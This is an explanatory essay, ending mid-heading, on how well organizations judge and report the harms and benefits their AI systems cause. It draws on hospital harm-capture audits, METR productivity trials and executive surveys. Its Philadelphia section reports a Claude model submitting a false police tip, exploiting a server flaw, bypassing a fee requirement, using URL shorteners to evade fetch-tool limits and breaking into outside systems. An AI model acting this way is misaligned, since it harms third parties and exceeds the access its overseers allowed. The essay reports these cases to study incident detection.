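# How reliable are deployers' own judgments about what their AI systems caused?

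## What a deployer is asked to judge, and how the judgment can be tested

Regulators, insurers, customers and survey researchers ask deployers what their AI systems caused. To answer, deployers have to use judgment as well as check their records, and that judgment can be wrong.

In a hypothetical hospital's emergency department, triage software reads a nurse's intake notes and suggests how urgently each patient needs a doctor. A woman arrives with pressure in her chest. The software suggests low urgency, the nurse accepts the suggestion, and four hours pass before a doctor recognizes a heart attack. Some weeks later, the hospital's insurer sends a form asking whether an AI system contributed to the delayed diagnosis, and someone at the hospital has to answer and sign it. Regulators ask similar questions. Under *Article 73* of the EU AI Act, the duty to report a serious incident depends on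 a causal link between the system and the harm, or the reasonable likelihood of one.

Under the EU AI Act, the hospital is a *deployer*, a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal purposes. The software firm is the *provider*, because it developed the system, or had it developed, and put it on the market or into service under its own name. An organization can be both, as the hospital would be if its data team had built the triage model for the hospital's own use. An AI company whose engineers write code with the company's own model is also both.

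Evidence about providers bears on deployers partly because of this overlap and partly because both face the same task. A provider that wants to know whether its model caused an accident lacks the same comparison that the hospital lacks, and has a similar stake in the answer. Both also hold data that outsiders lack. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) observes that developers and deployers can collect comprehensive incident data on their own systems, while public databases depend on press coverage and voluntary submissions. But the provider knows more about the model and less about the ward than the deployer does, and only the provider has a product to sell.

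A *self-report* is any statement by an organization or its staff about its own systems or their effects, such as a line in the hospital's newsletter about shorter waiting times. The insurer's form requires an *attestation*, which is a formal self-report that is made to a regulator, customer or insurer and that the signer can be held responsible for.

A hospital that answers yes on that form makes a *causal attribution*, a judgment that a particular cause wholly or partly produced a particular outcome. The judgment depends on a *counterfactual*, which here is what would have happened to this patient if the hospital had not used the software. Nobody can observe that, and it is unclear which alternative the insurer has in mind. The nurse might have decided alone or followed a paper protocol, and the woman might have waited ten minutes in one case and four hours in the other.

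*Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) illustrates the difficulty with a lawsuit in which more than three thousand women blamed the drug Lipitor for their diabetes. The plaintiffs had to show that the drug can cause diabetes, and then that it had done so in the individual women. The court was willing to consider the general claim only for the highest dose. In the two cases chosen for close study, it held that the plaintiffs had not established the individual claim. The question on the hospital's form is also about causation in an individual case.

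### From the event to the record

An event becomes an official record that someone uses in five steps. Somebody notices the effect, judges its cause, decides whether to disclose it and words the answer; then somebody else relies on it. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) describe a similar funnel for public incident databases and note that biases at successive stages multiply. If four in five cases get through each of the first four steps, 41 in 100 reach the record.

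The hospital may never notice the harm if the software slightly underrates chest pain in women. Many women would wait somewhat longer, but none of those waits would prompt an inquiry, whereas a heart attack in the waiting room is hard to overlook. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 reported incidents involving children, warns that harms that accumulate slowly rarely produce a discrete event to report.

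If the case does reach a reviewer, the reviewer may see that the nurse had the final say and attribute the delay to human error, without asking whether the nurse deferred to the screen. *AI Triage in Primary Care* treats safety as a matter of how tools, people and routines interact, which means the software and the nurse can both be causes. The reviewer could also make the opposite mistake and blame the software when every nurse on duty would have made the same decision without the software. The hospital's lawyers may then decide that an unproven suspicion does not belong on the form.

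The wording of a reporting template can change a deployer's answer even when the deployer's belief about the cause stays the same. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares several templates. The European Commission asks an open question about the likely cause. The OECD asks reporters to distinguish a direct cause from a contributing factor and offers categories such as overreliance and human error. Our hospital could honestly write "nurse's misjudgment" for the Commission and tick "contributing factor" for the OECD.

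The last error occurs when readers misinterpret a report or the absence of reports. An insurer may treat the hospital's "no" as evidence that the product is safe, or a regulator may assume that a year without reports was free of harm. Counting reports can also mislead, even if each one is accurate, because, as Mengesha and colleagues point out, the total depends on how readily people report, how widely the system is used, and how often each use does harm.

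### Three kinds of statement

Some statements concern benefits. The hospital might tell a survey that the software saves nurses four minutes per patient, which is a claim about an average over thousands of patients. That claim is incomplete unless the hospital also counts the mistakes. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) defines time saved as a counterfactual comparison of two whole workflows, one with the tool and one without, each followed until someone uses the result. Dividing the minutes saved per task by the extra errors per task gives the time per error at which the tool stops saving time overall. A tool that saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three more errors per hundred tasks saves time only if each error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with, and a missed heart attack takes more than that.

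Statements about workforce effects differ because they also involve a motive. If the hospital announces that it cut twelve clerical posts because of AI, it is giving its managers' reason for their own decision as well as reporting an effect. The counterfactual is the number of clerks the hospital would have employed on the same budget without the software.

The remaining kind is harms, such as accidents, wrong decisions and delayed diagnoses. A judgment about a harm usually concerns one person on one day, so the best method for checking claims about averages is a poor way to test it.

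### What a statement can be compared with

In a *randomized trial*, chance determines who uses the system, so the difference in outcomes between the groups estimates the system's effect. This is the strongest comparison available for claims about benefits. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker et al., 2025) reports such a trial, run at METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip determined whether the developer could use AI. With early-2025 tools, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Lijo notes that the developers misjudged their own speedup by about 40 percentage points, and METR (2025) considered that misjudgment a much more robust finding than the slowdown.

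A trial can misestimate AI's effect if developers drop out or withhold tasks. When METR (2026) repeated the exercise from August 2025 with newer tools, 30% to 50% of the developers said they were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. The trial estimated that AI reduced task time by 18% for returning developers and 4% for new recruits, but both margins of error included no effect. METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger, since the tasks and people that gain most from AI had dropped out.

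Even a perfect trial yields averages. From METR's early-2025 data, Lijo calculates that AI could have helped on as few as 3% of the tasks or as many as 82%. For a single harm, Dawid and Musio derive the limits exactly. Write p₁ for the probability of the bad outcome with the system, p₀ for the probability without it, and PC for the probability that the system caused the outcome in a given case where it occurred. Then

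max(0, 1 − p₀/p₁) ≤ PC ≤ min(1, (1 − p₀)/p₁)

provided that the patient resembles those in the trial and that her exposure to the system is unrelated to how she would have fared with or without it. Suppose the software raises the share of missed heart attacks from 2% to 3%. The probability that it caused this particular miss then lies anywhere between one third and 1. Now suppose that it lowers the share from 3% to 2%. The bounds become 0 and 1, which is no information. A hospital could thus hold excellent evidence that its software saves lives and still be unable to tell from that evidence whether it harmed this woman.

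*System logs* give more direct evidence about a single case. The hospital can look up what the software suggested, when, and whether the nurse overrode it. But a log covers only what happened, and only the part that someone chose to record. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of incidents in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the cases. They add that no single organization can see all the signals of harm. The triage log would contain the low urgency score, but not the nurse's reasons for accepting it or a diagnosis that another hospital made the next day.

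In an independent *audit*, someone other than the statement's author checks it against records or new measurements. The main weakness is that the auditor often depends on records the deployer kept, and must still estimate the counterfactual. A systematic review, *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, gives an idea of how much uncertainty this leaves. In the studies it covers, the software rated between 2% and 17.2% of cases as less urgent than they were, yet no study reported a serious adverse event attributable to AI triage. The lowest rate may reflect a stricter definition limited to harm.

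An auditor's expectations also affect how much they check. Lijo tested this with an AI model that checked AI-written financial briefs, some with planted errors. When the prompt gave the true error rate of 30%, the model let no wrong figure through. When the prompt gave the rate as 3%, the model usually checked nothing, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Human auditors may behave differently, but one who already trusts the deployer also has less reason to check the files.

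The remaining comparison is with a *second reporting channel*, such as patient complaints or insurance claims. Workplace injury data show that a second channel can reveal missed cases but may be incomplete too. *Self-Reported Work-Related Injury or Illness* (Marcum, Chin and colleagues, 2017) cites studies that estimate the US government's survey of employers misses 20% to 70% of cases compared with workers' compensation claims, which also fall short of the true number. *Spatial Discrepancies Between Health and Social Security Reports* says that Brazil's health system recorded an average of about 170,000 work-related injuries and diseases a year, while the social security ministry recorded about 651,000. A gap that large is a reason to doubt the smaller figure, but it doesn't show that the larger one is right.

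Statisticians can sometimes use a method called capture–recapture to estimate how many cases two channels both missed. *Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries among precarious and non-precarious workers in Sweden* (Kreshpaj, Bodin and colleagues, 2021) applies it to the national injury register and an insurer's records. In the method's simplest form, if one list has 60 cases, the other has 50, and 30 appear on both, the estimated total is 60 × 50 / 30 = 100. The two lists together contain 80 different cases, so about 20 are on neither. The calculation assumes that being on one list does not affect the chance of being on the other. If both lists tend to miss the same inconspicuous cases, the true total is higher than the estimate.

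### Counting the errors

Given a standard of truth, two numbers describe the accuracy of a set of yes-or-no reports. *Sensitivity* is the share of AI-caused events that the reports identify. *Specificity* is the share of cases without an AI-caused event that the reports correctly identify as having none. Suppose an expert panel has reviewed 1,000 delayed diagnoses at many hospitals and is right about each one.

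| | Software contributed | Software did not contribute | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital declares a contribution | 30 | 19 | 49 |
| Hospital declares none | 20 | 931 | 951 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity here is 30 out of 50, or 60%, and specificity is 931 out of 950, or 98%. The hospitals missed 20 real cases and declared 19 false ones. These errors nearly cancel out, so the reporting would look almost perfect to anyone who compared only the totals, 49 contributions declared by the hospitals and 50 found by the panel. The CDC, the US public health agency, notes in its disease surveillance guidelines that measuring sensitivity usually requires data from outside the reporting system, such as medical records. It also notes that a system with low sensitivity can still track a trend if the sensitivity stays reasonably constant. Greater awareness can change the sensitivity, raising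 the number of reports even when the number of events stays the same.

How much errors matter depends on whether they tend in one direction. If a thousand hospitals guess the minutes saved per patient with only *random error*, their guesses will scatter evenly around the truth and the average will be close to right. If most of them remember the smooth shifts and forget the bad ones, this *consistent bias* will make the average too high, and asking another thousand hospitals will not help. In yes-or-no reports about rare events, random errors do not cancel out either. If the hospitals in the table erred in a random 5% of all cases, they would miss two or three of the 50 real contributions and add 47 or 48 false ones. They would then report about 95 contributions, nearly double the true number.

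An investigator cannot tell from these figures whether the signer believed the answer. An honest hospital may write "no" because it misjudged the cause, perhaps through *self-serving attribution*, the tendency to credit oneself for good outcomes and blame outside causes for bad ones, while a dishonest hospital writes "no" knowing that the software contributed. The table counts both answers the same way. To tell them apart, an investigator needs evidence of what the hospital knew when it signed, such as an internal review or an earlier draft of the form. The threat of a penalty may deter a lie, but it cannot help an honest signer who doesn't know what would have happened without the software. A hospital may also fall between the two, if it suspects what the log contains and decides not to open it.

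## Whether the organization notices the effect at all

A hospital that reports no AI incidents for the year may be perfectly sincere. Its report is still worth little to an insurer if the hospital would probably have written the same thing after a bad year. Say that an organization has had n harmful events and has a chance s of noticing each one, independently of the others. The chance that it notices none of them is

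(1 − s)ⁿ

If an organization has five events and s is 14%, roughly the figure federal inspectors once found for patient harm in US hospitals, the chance that it notices none of them is 47%. Nearly half of such organizations could therefore truthfully say that they knew of no incident. Assuming independence is also generous, because an organization will miss all five events if they are of a kind it has no means of seeing.

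AI systems can easily produce harms of that kind. Some affect people outside the organization. A landlord whose screening software wrongly rejects an applicant never sees that applicant pay rent on time elsewhere, because the landlord has payment records only for accepted applicants. Other harms appear only in aggregate. Suppose triage software raises the share of heart attacks that a hospital misses from 2% to 3%. If the hospital sees 200 heart attacks a year, it should expect six misses instead of four, but even without the software it would miss six or more in about one year in five by chance.

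A wrong output may also look like an ordinary mistake. Nurses misjudged chest pain before they had software, and a clerk who finds a wrong figure in an AI-drafted letter will probably just correct it. Often no log links the output to the outcome. Nobody will see that low triage scores keep preceding heart attacks unless someone matches the scores to the cardiology department's diagnoses.

### How much patient harm hospitals capture

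The best measurements of what organizations fail to notice come from American hospitals. They cover all kinds of patient harm, including infections, falls and bleeding from blood thinners, most of it unrelated to AI.

The inspectors, from the Office of Inspector General (OIG) of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), took a random sample of 780 patients discharged from hospital in October 2008. All were insured by Medicare, the federal program that mainly covers older Americans. Diagnosis codes, readmissions and a nurse's review of the records were used to flag possible problems. Physicians then reviewed the records of 420 cases and identified 302 events in which medical care had harmed the patient. For *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), the inspectors then asked the hospitals whether their incident reporting systems had captured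 each event. In 2025 they published a follow-up, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, on patients discharged ten years after the first group.

| | 2012 study | 2025 follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Month of discharge | October 2008 | October 2018 |
| Patients sampled | 780 | 770 |
| Harm events found in medical records | 302 | 299 |
| Events for which hospitals answered | 293 | 266 |
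| Systems that counted | Incident reporting | Incident reporting and other surveillance |
| Captured | 14% | 35% |
| Not captured | 86% | 49% |
| Unclear | none | 16% |

All 189 hospitals that answered in the first study had a system meant to capture every instance of patient harm. Even among the 18 events that left a patient dead or permanently disabled, staff had reported only two. The true share of events captured may have been somewhat higher than 14%, because HHS OIG asked about events two years old, and some hospitals may have lost the reports or chosen not to hand them over.

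In the follow-up, sensitivity is between 35% and 51%, depending on whether the unclear cases were captured. Part of this apparent improvement may come from counting more kinds of system. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that medical record reviews flagged 54% of the captured events and real-time patient monitoring flagged 40%. Neither method depends on staff choosing to file a report. The systems were again no more likely to capture severe harm than temporary harm.

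The reasons for the gaps matter more for AI than the rates do. In the first study, hospital administrators supplied them, partly by guessing what their staff had thought. They believed that staff had not recognized 62% of all the events as reportable. Sometimes there had been no perceptible error (12% of all events), the harm was an expected outcome or side effect (12%), the harm was slight or soon put right (11%), the event was too common to stand out (8%), or symptoms appeared only after the patient had gone home (5%). Another 25% of events were of a type that staff normally reported but had not this time. Administrators suspected that staff had lacked the time or assumed a colleague would do it. Staff reported every patient fall in the sample, but only one of 17 events related to catheters. A fall happens at one moment and hospitals train people to report it, whereas a urinary infection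 develops over days and is routine on a ward.

Staff gave similar answers in the follow-up. According to TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported*, they did not consider 46% of the missed events to be harm, and in 20% they could not distinguish the event from the patient's underlying disease. For another 16%, capturing such events was not standard practice (Fierce Healthcare gives 18%). The difficulty with underlying disease is the most likely to recur with AI. A patient already ill might have deteriorated anyway, just as a nurse might have misjudged the chest pain anyway, and staff who assume so see no incident to report.

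RACmonitor's *Are 25 Percent of Hospital Patients Really Harmed?* rejects the inspectors' idea of harm. It argues that most of the events were well-known side effects of proper treatment, for example when a stroke patient developed pneumonia after doctors rightly inserted a feeding tube. The objection has some force, since a hospital that doesn't record such a case in its incident system has not necessarily overlooked anything. But it cannot explain most of the gap. Even excluding every event in the 2012 figures that staff supposedly did not see as reportable, the hospitals captured only a little over a third of the events that their own administrators expected staff to report.

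A legal duty to report does not solve the problem either. State rules required hospitals to report 35 of the 293 events in the first study, but hospitals reported only three. HHS OIG's *Few Adverse Events in Hospitals Were Reported* found that hospitals' internal systems had never identified most of the other 32, so hospitals probably failed to report more because they didn't know about the events than because they were hiding them. Hospitals also fail to report events that they do capture. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) found that hospitals had reported only five of the 15 captured events that they had to report to a state or to the federal agency that runs Medicare. One hospital did not report a bowel infection because it believed that the patient had arrived with it, but the inspectors' physicians concluded that the infection had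 developed more than three days after admission.

Neither the 14% nor the 35% applies directly to AI incidents. Unlike a catheter, software can record its own outputs, which should make some AI harms easier to find. But hospitals keep detailed charts that a physician can reread years later, and they employ patient safety staff. Few landlords, banks or employers have anything comparable for the people their software affects.

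### Whether hospitals test their predictive models

A deployer can look for harm without waiting for an incident, by comparing the system's outputs with what later happened to its own patients or customers. In *Health Affairs*, Nong and colleagues (2025) used a 2023 American Hospital Association survey to examine how many US hospitals do this for predictive models, which estimate the likelihood of outcomes such as a patient deteriorating or missing an appointment. About 65% of the hospitals used such models. Of these, 61% had evaluated them for accuracy on their own data, as MedTech Dive reports, and only 44% had evaluated them locally for bias, according to Healthcare Dive.

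About four in ten of the hospitals that used models reported no local test of accuracy. They may have relied on the vendor's figures, which do not always hold for another hospital's patients. Outside researchers found this problem with a sepsis warning model from the records company Epic. Harm is especially hard to notice without a bias test, because a model can perform well on average while underestimating the risk of one group.

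Testing was more common in hospitals that had built their own models, had high operating margins or belonged to a larger health system. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* lists reasons Nong and colleagues suggest for not testing, including cost, a lack of technical capacity and the belief that nobody requires it. They also suggest that some hospitals underestimate the potential harm. Those hospitals are unlikely to discover their mistake if they don't test.

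More recent figures look better, though they leave much uncertain. According to a data brief by ASTP (2025), the federal office for health information technology, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. Most hospitals said they evaluated models for accuracy and bias and monitored them after installation, but fewer did so for all or most of their models. A hospital that has tested only one of its ten models can therefore count as a hospital that tests. Three-quarters of hospitals also said that several bodies shared responsibility for evaluation. This may bring in more expertise, or it may lead each body to assume that another has done the checking, which is what administrators suspected had happened when staff did not report patient harm.

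All of these figures are self-reported, and nobody checked whether the tests took place or were good enough to detect a harmful model. Hospitals have a reason to appear careful, so the true rates of adequate testing are probably lower.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

Good records do not guarantee that anyone notices what is in them. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic, as both provider and deployer, had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 think up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, through which the Philadelphia police collect tips about open homicide cases. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model filled in the form and indicated that it might have information about one of the murders.

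The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on October 7 (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026), 81 days after the event. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) cites a TechCrunch report that Anthropic itself discovered the incident only after more than two months. If this is right, the company took at most 19 days to notify the police after discovering the incident, and most of the delay came before Anthropic noticed it.

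The evidence was split between Anthropic, which had a record of the model's actions, and the police, who had a tip that gave them no reason to connect it to an AI company. Once the police knew what to look for, they found the tip in their records and confirmed that it had been marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes four kinds of behavior. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a token or fee requirement to reach data, and used URL shorteners to get around limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic judged that the cases it had identified so far had "minimal real-world impact". It said it had notified every government agency involved and was changing its training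 to make such behavior less likely. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

The police took a harsher view. They said that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families, and that technology companies must prevent their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. According to *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026), they also complained that nobody had informed them for months. The police department's own records support Anthropic's assessment of the impact in this case. But the handling of tips on the website kept the harm small, and Anthropic's monitoring played no part. Detectives might have spent weeks on a more plausible tip before anybody at the company knew.

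An earlier episode suggests why such events are hard to find even with complete transcripts. In July, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. The company found them in August while assembling material to share with METR, and they contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged for signs of internet access, and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

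A deployer that had stopped after the July scan would have reported three incidents in good faith, with a sensitivity of at most 75%. Few deployers could run a search as large as the later one. A small firm that rents a model through a vendor's website may not have the transcripts.

### What executives say in surveys

Consulting firms that ask executives whether AI has caused their companies trouble get very different answers. In McKinsey's *The State of AI in 2025*, 51% of respondents whose organizations used AI said the organization had seen at least one negative consequence. In a 2025 EY survey of 975 senior executives at companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 99% reported financial losses from AI-related risks, and 64% put the losses above $1 million.

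This order is surprising, because financial losses are a narrower category than negative consequences. Company size probably explains some of the difference, since large companies run more systems and so have more chances for something to go wrong. Definitions matter too. The risks EY's respondents reported most often were breaches of AI regulations (57%), setbacks to sustainability goals (55%) and biased outputs (53%). A company whose data centers used more electricity than planned could count that as an AI loss in EY's survey, but an executive asked about negative consequences might think of wrong answers given to customers.

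Differences in detection could produce the same gap even if the definitions matched. Suppose every company in two groups has had exactly five incidents. If companies in the first group notice 14% of their incidents and those in the second notice 60%, then by the formula above 53% of the first group and 99% of the second will know of at least one. These detection rates are illustrative, not estimates for either survey, but they give results close to the published rates without any difference in actual harm. An executive also has to hear about an incident before reporting it in a survey, and is unlikely to hear that a clerk quietly corrected a wrong figure.

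Both firms have a commercial interest in the results. They sell advice on managing AI, and reports of frequent, costly incidents help sell it, although McKinsey also sells help with adopting AI and so has less to gain from frightening clients. Neither survey checked the answers against company records. Because 99% of respondents answered yes to EY's question, it cannot separate careful companies from careless ones. Answers to McKinsey's question varied more, but the variation may reflect how closely companies look for problems. An insurer that used those answers to set premiums might charge more to the company with better monitoring.

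## Judging what would have happened without the system

An organization that notices a change after installing an AI system must work out how much of it the system caused. Suppose patients at our hypothetical hospital waited 50 minutes on average before the triage software arrived and 40 minutes six months later. In the meantime, the hospital hired two nurses and the flu season ended. If the average wait would have fallen to 43 minutes without the software, the software shortened it by three minutes, and the hospital would be wrong to credit it with all ten.

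Write Y₁ for the hospital's average wait after six months with the software, Y₀ for the average wait in the same weeks without it, and B for the average wait before. A before-and-after comparison gives

Y₁ − B = (Y₁ − Y₀) + (Y₀ − B)

The first bracket is the software's effect, a reduction of three minutes here, and the second is the seven-minute reduction that would have happened anyway. The hospital's records contain the time with the software (Y₁) and the time before it was introduced (B), but they cannot contain what the time would have been without it over the same period (Y₀). Anyone who credits the software with all ten minutes has used B in place of Y₀, usually without noticing.

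Even careful people can credit a tool with a change that would have happened without it. *Dear Diary* (Butler, Suh and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial at a large software company in which researchers randomly gave some engineers GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, for three weeks and asked a control group to avoid such tools. The engineers rated how strongly they agreed that they had a unique set of technical skills. The average rating rose from 4.22 to 4.46 in the Copilot group and from 4.23 to 4.46 in the control group. Someone who saw only the Copilot group's ratings might credit the tool with the increase. Butler and colleagues suspect that engineers in both groups had grown surer of themselves as they saw more of what AI could not do.

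People also judge a tool by how the work feels. A nurse who no longer has to look up the protocol may think she is working faster when she is only less tired. Memory can also mislead, since the day the software detected a stroke is easier to recall than the afternoons the nurse spent overriding it. Both tendencies would lead people to overestimate a tool's benefit, though there is little evidence that this happens with AI.

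### Job trainees and entrepreneurs

Economists have tested such judgments against randomized trials in programs unrelated to AI. Smith, Whalley and Wilcox (2006), in *Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?*, used a trial of the main US job-training program for disadvantaged people in the 1980s and 1990s. The trial randomly assigned 20,601 applicants at 16 sites, usually giving about two-thirds of them access to the program. About 18 months later, participants reported in a survey whether the program had helped them get a job or perform better on the job.

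Nobody can observe the program's effect on one participant, so the economists estimated it in two ways. One method compared treatment and control groups within many subgroups. The other assumed that a person would hold the same rank with or without the program, and compared the two groups rank by rank. Participants' answers had little relationship with either estimate.

The answers were, however, related to how people were doing in the labor market, how much their earnings had changed since before the program, and which kind of training they had received. Smith and colleagues explain this with an idea from psychology, that people asked about causes behave as "lay scientists". Some look at rough data, such as their own pay before and after. Others apply a folk theory, for example that a costly service must do more good than a cheap one. A deployer could likewise assume that a system must do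 more good because it took a year and a large budget to install.

Participants may also have meant something different from what the economists measured. Someone might say yes because they expected the course to lead to a better job, or because it was good for morale. This is a weaker defense of their answers than it would be for a vaguer question, since the survey question was specifically about work. But yes-or-no answers can capture only crude differences in benefit.

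In a later book, *Are Participants Good Evaluators?* (2021), Smith, Whalley and Wilcox added two more experiments. For the National Supported Work program, they again found essentially no relationship between participants' assessments and the estimated effects. For Connecticut's Jobs First welfare program, they found a modest positive relationship, mainly among older participants. They suspect the relationship was stronger for Jobs First because its question was worded differently, but they did not test this by asking the same people both questions.

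Entrepreneurs resemble deployers more than job trainees do, because they run an organization and keep accounts. A Nigerian business plan competition randomly assigned grants averaging about $50,000. McKenzie (2017), in *Identifying and Spurring High-Growth Entrepreneurship*, found that winning a grant led more people to start firms, helped more firms survive, and raised sales, profits and employment.

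In *Can business owners form accurate counterfactuals?*, McKenzie (2016) then asked winners to imagine that they had not received the grant, and losers to imagine that they had. Each person estimated the percentage chance that they would be running a firm, how many employees they would have and their monthly sales.

Applicants who did not win a grant were about right on how much it would have raised their chance of running a firm. McKenzie cautions that this may owe little to insight, because the true effect may have been close to the largest possible. If nearly every winner runs a firm, losers who simply assume they would have run one too will be nearly right. Firm size had no such ceiling, and losers greatly overestimated how much a grant would have increased it.

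Grant winners overestimated the grant's effect on both their chance of running a firm and the firm's growth. They knew how their own firms were doing, so they must have underestimated how well they would have done without the grant. A deployer likewise knows how it is doing with the system but has to imagine how it would have done without it.

The answers also did not show which groups of participants had benefited most. For an insurer or regulator, this is a worse problem than exaggeration. If every hospital reported twice its true benefit, the ranking of hospitals would still be right and a reader could halve the figures to correct them, but no such correction can recover the ranking when it is wrong too.

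### What METR's developers believed and what METR measured

By spring 2026, METR knew of only one study that had collected survey answers and field-experiment results from the same people on the same measure of AI's effect on productivity. It was METR's own trial from early 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen experienced programmers completed 246 tasks in open-source projects, where they had worked for five years on average. The tasks took about two hours each. The effect METR wanted to estimate was

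S = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time with AI not allowed) − 1

so that −50% would mean that AI halved the time and +50% that it added half as much again.

Developers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and then a coin flip decided whether they could use AI on it. After the study, they estimated how much AI had changed their times. METR also asked 34 economics experts and 54 machine learning experts to predict the result, paying them more for closer predictions. The table compares these predictions and estimates with the measurements, including those from the repeat experiment METR began in August 2025.

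| | Change in task time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' forecast, early 2025 | −24% | |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | |
| Economics experts' forecast | −39% | |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% | |
| Measured, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Measured from August 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Measured from August 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

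In early 2025, the developers believed that AI had reduced the time they spent on their work by a fifth, when it had increased it by about that much. The interval around the measured slowdown is wide, but even at its most favorable end, a 2% slowdown, the developers would have been wrong by 22 percentage points. Experience did little to correct them, since their estimate after the study was only four points lower than their forecast.

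Yet the developers were reasonably good at judging how long tasks take. The correlation between forecast and actual times was 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. METR measured the slowdown using the developers' own reports of the time they spent, and found similar slowdowns with alternative measures. So the developers gave usable answers about durations but got the direction of AI's effect wrong. They could observe how long a task took, but not how long it would have taken the other way, because nobody does the same task afresh both with AI and without it.

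Screen recordings offer a possible explanation. On the 74 tasks with usable recordings, developers allowed to use AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share prompting the AI, waiting for it, reviewing its output or doing nothing visible. An hour with less typing may seem shorter or more productive. Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, but METR could not establish whether they had traded speed for ease. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, but they may also have remembered those better than the rejected ones because the accepted suggestions stayed in their code.

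The slowdown finding is now dated. The developers worked between February and June 2025, mainly using the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models, on large, mature projects they knew very well. METR warned then that newer tools might speed up the same people. The developers' misjudgment remains relevant because, even with better tools, nobody can observe how long the same work would have taken without AI.

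METR repeated the experiment with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks to update its speed estimate. Both new estimates point to a speedup, but in its February 2026 update METR called the data an unreliable signal, mainly because some developers had declined to take part or withheld tasks rather than work without AI. One developer admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably discouraged some other developers from taking part.

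Suppose that all tasks take equally long without AI, and that AI halves the time for half of them and does nothing for the rest. The true saving is 25%. If developers keep half of the tasks that AI would speed up out of the experiment, one in three of the remaining tasks benefits instead of one in two, and the measured saving drops to 17%.

Other problems arose after the coin flip. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others ran AI agents in the background while working on something else, and found it hard to say how long a task had taken. Their reported times, which had worked well enough as a measure in early 2025, therefore became less dependable too.

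METR believes the true speedup is larger than these estimates, largely because of what developers said in interviews and surveys. Developers had been very wrong a year earlier, which is a reason to doubt this evidence. The refusals are somewhat better evidence, since people gave up paid work to avoid working without AI. But they show only how much developers expected to gain, and developers in the first trial had expected to gain 24%.

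### Faster work and more valuable work

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, about how AI had affected their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. METR also asked, in three different wordings, how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times.

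Both answers can be true of the same person. Consider an analyst who used to spend a 40-hour week on reports. With AI, the same reports take 30 hours, and the analyst spends the other ten building interactive charts that would have taken 90 hours by hand. The week's work would have taken 130 hours without AI, so the analyst is more than three times as fast. But nobody built the charts before because they weren't worth 90 hours of work. If they are worth as much to the employer as eight hours of reports, the week's work is now worth 48 hours of reports instead of 40, or 1.2 times as much. For this reason, METR expects speed to overstate value, and it suspects that people tend to think of speed even when asked about value.

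The answers also depended on how METR described the counterfactual. METR designed two of the value questions to be roughly equivalent, but respondents answered them noticeably differently. One asked how long the respondent would have needed to deliver equally valuable work without AI, and the other asked what fraction of that value the respondent would have produced. Respondents were otherwise fairly consistent, and METR removed only 3% of them for contradictory answers, but consistency is weak evidence of accuracy. The developers in the 2025 trial were also consistent, with a forecast of 24% and a later estimate of 20%.

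METR could check only a few claims against actual work. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR found public output from two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain, at least as far as an outsider could see. METR chose these cases for their extreme answers, so they are weak evidence about the median respondent.

METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. They knew about the 2025 trial, so they may have corrected their estimates toward the truth, or overcorrected. Alternatively, AI may be less suited to their work. METR weakly favors the first explanation. The sample is another weakness, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those with strong views about AI may have been more willing to respond.

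### Perceptions beside activity logs

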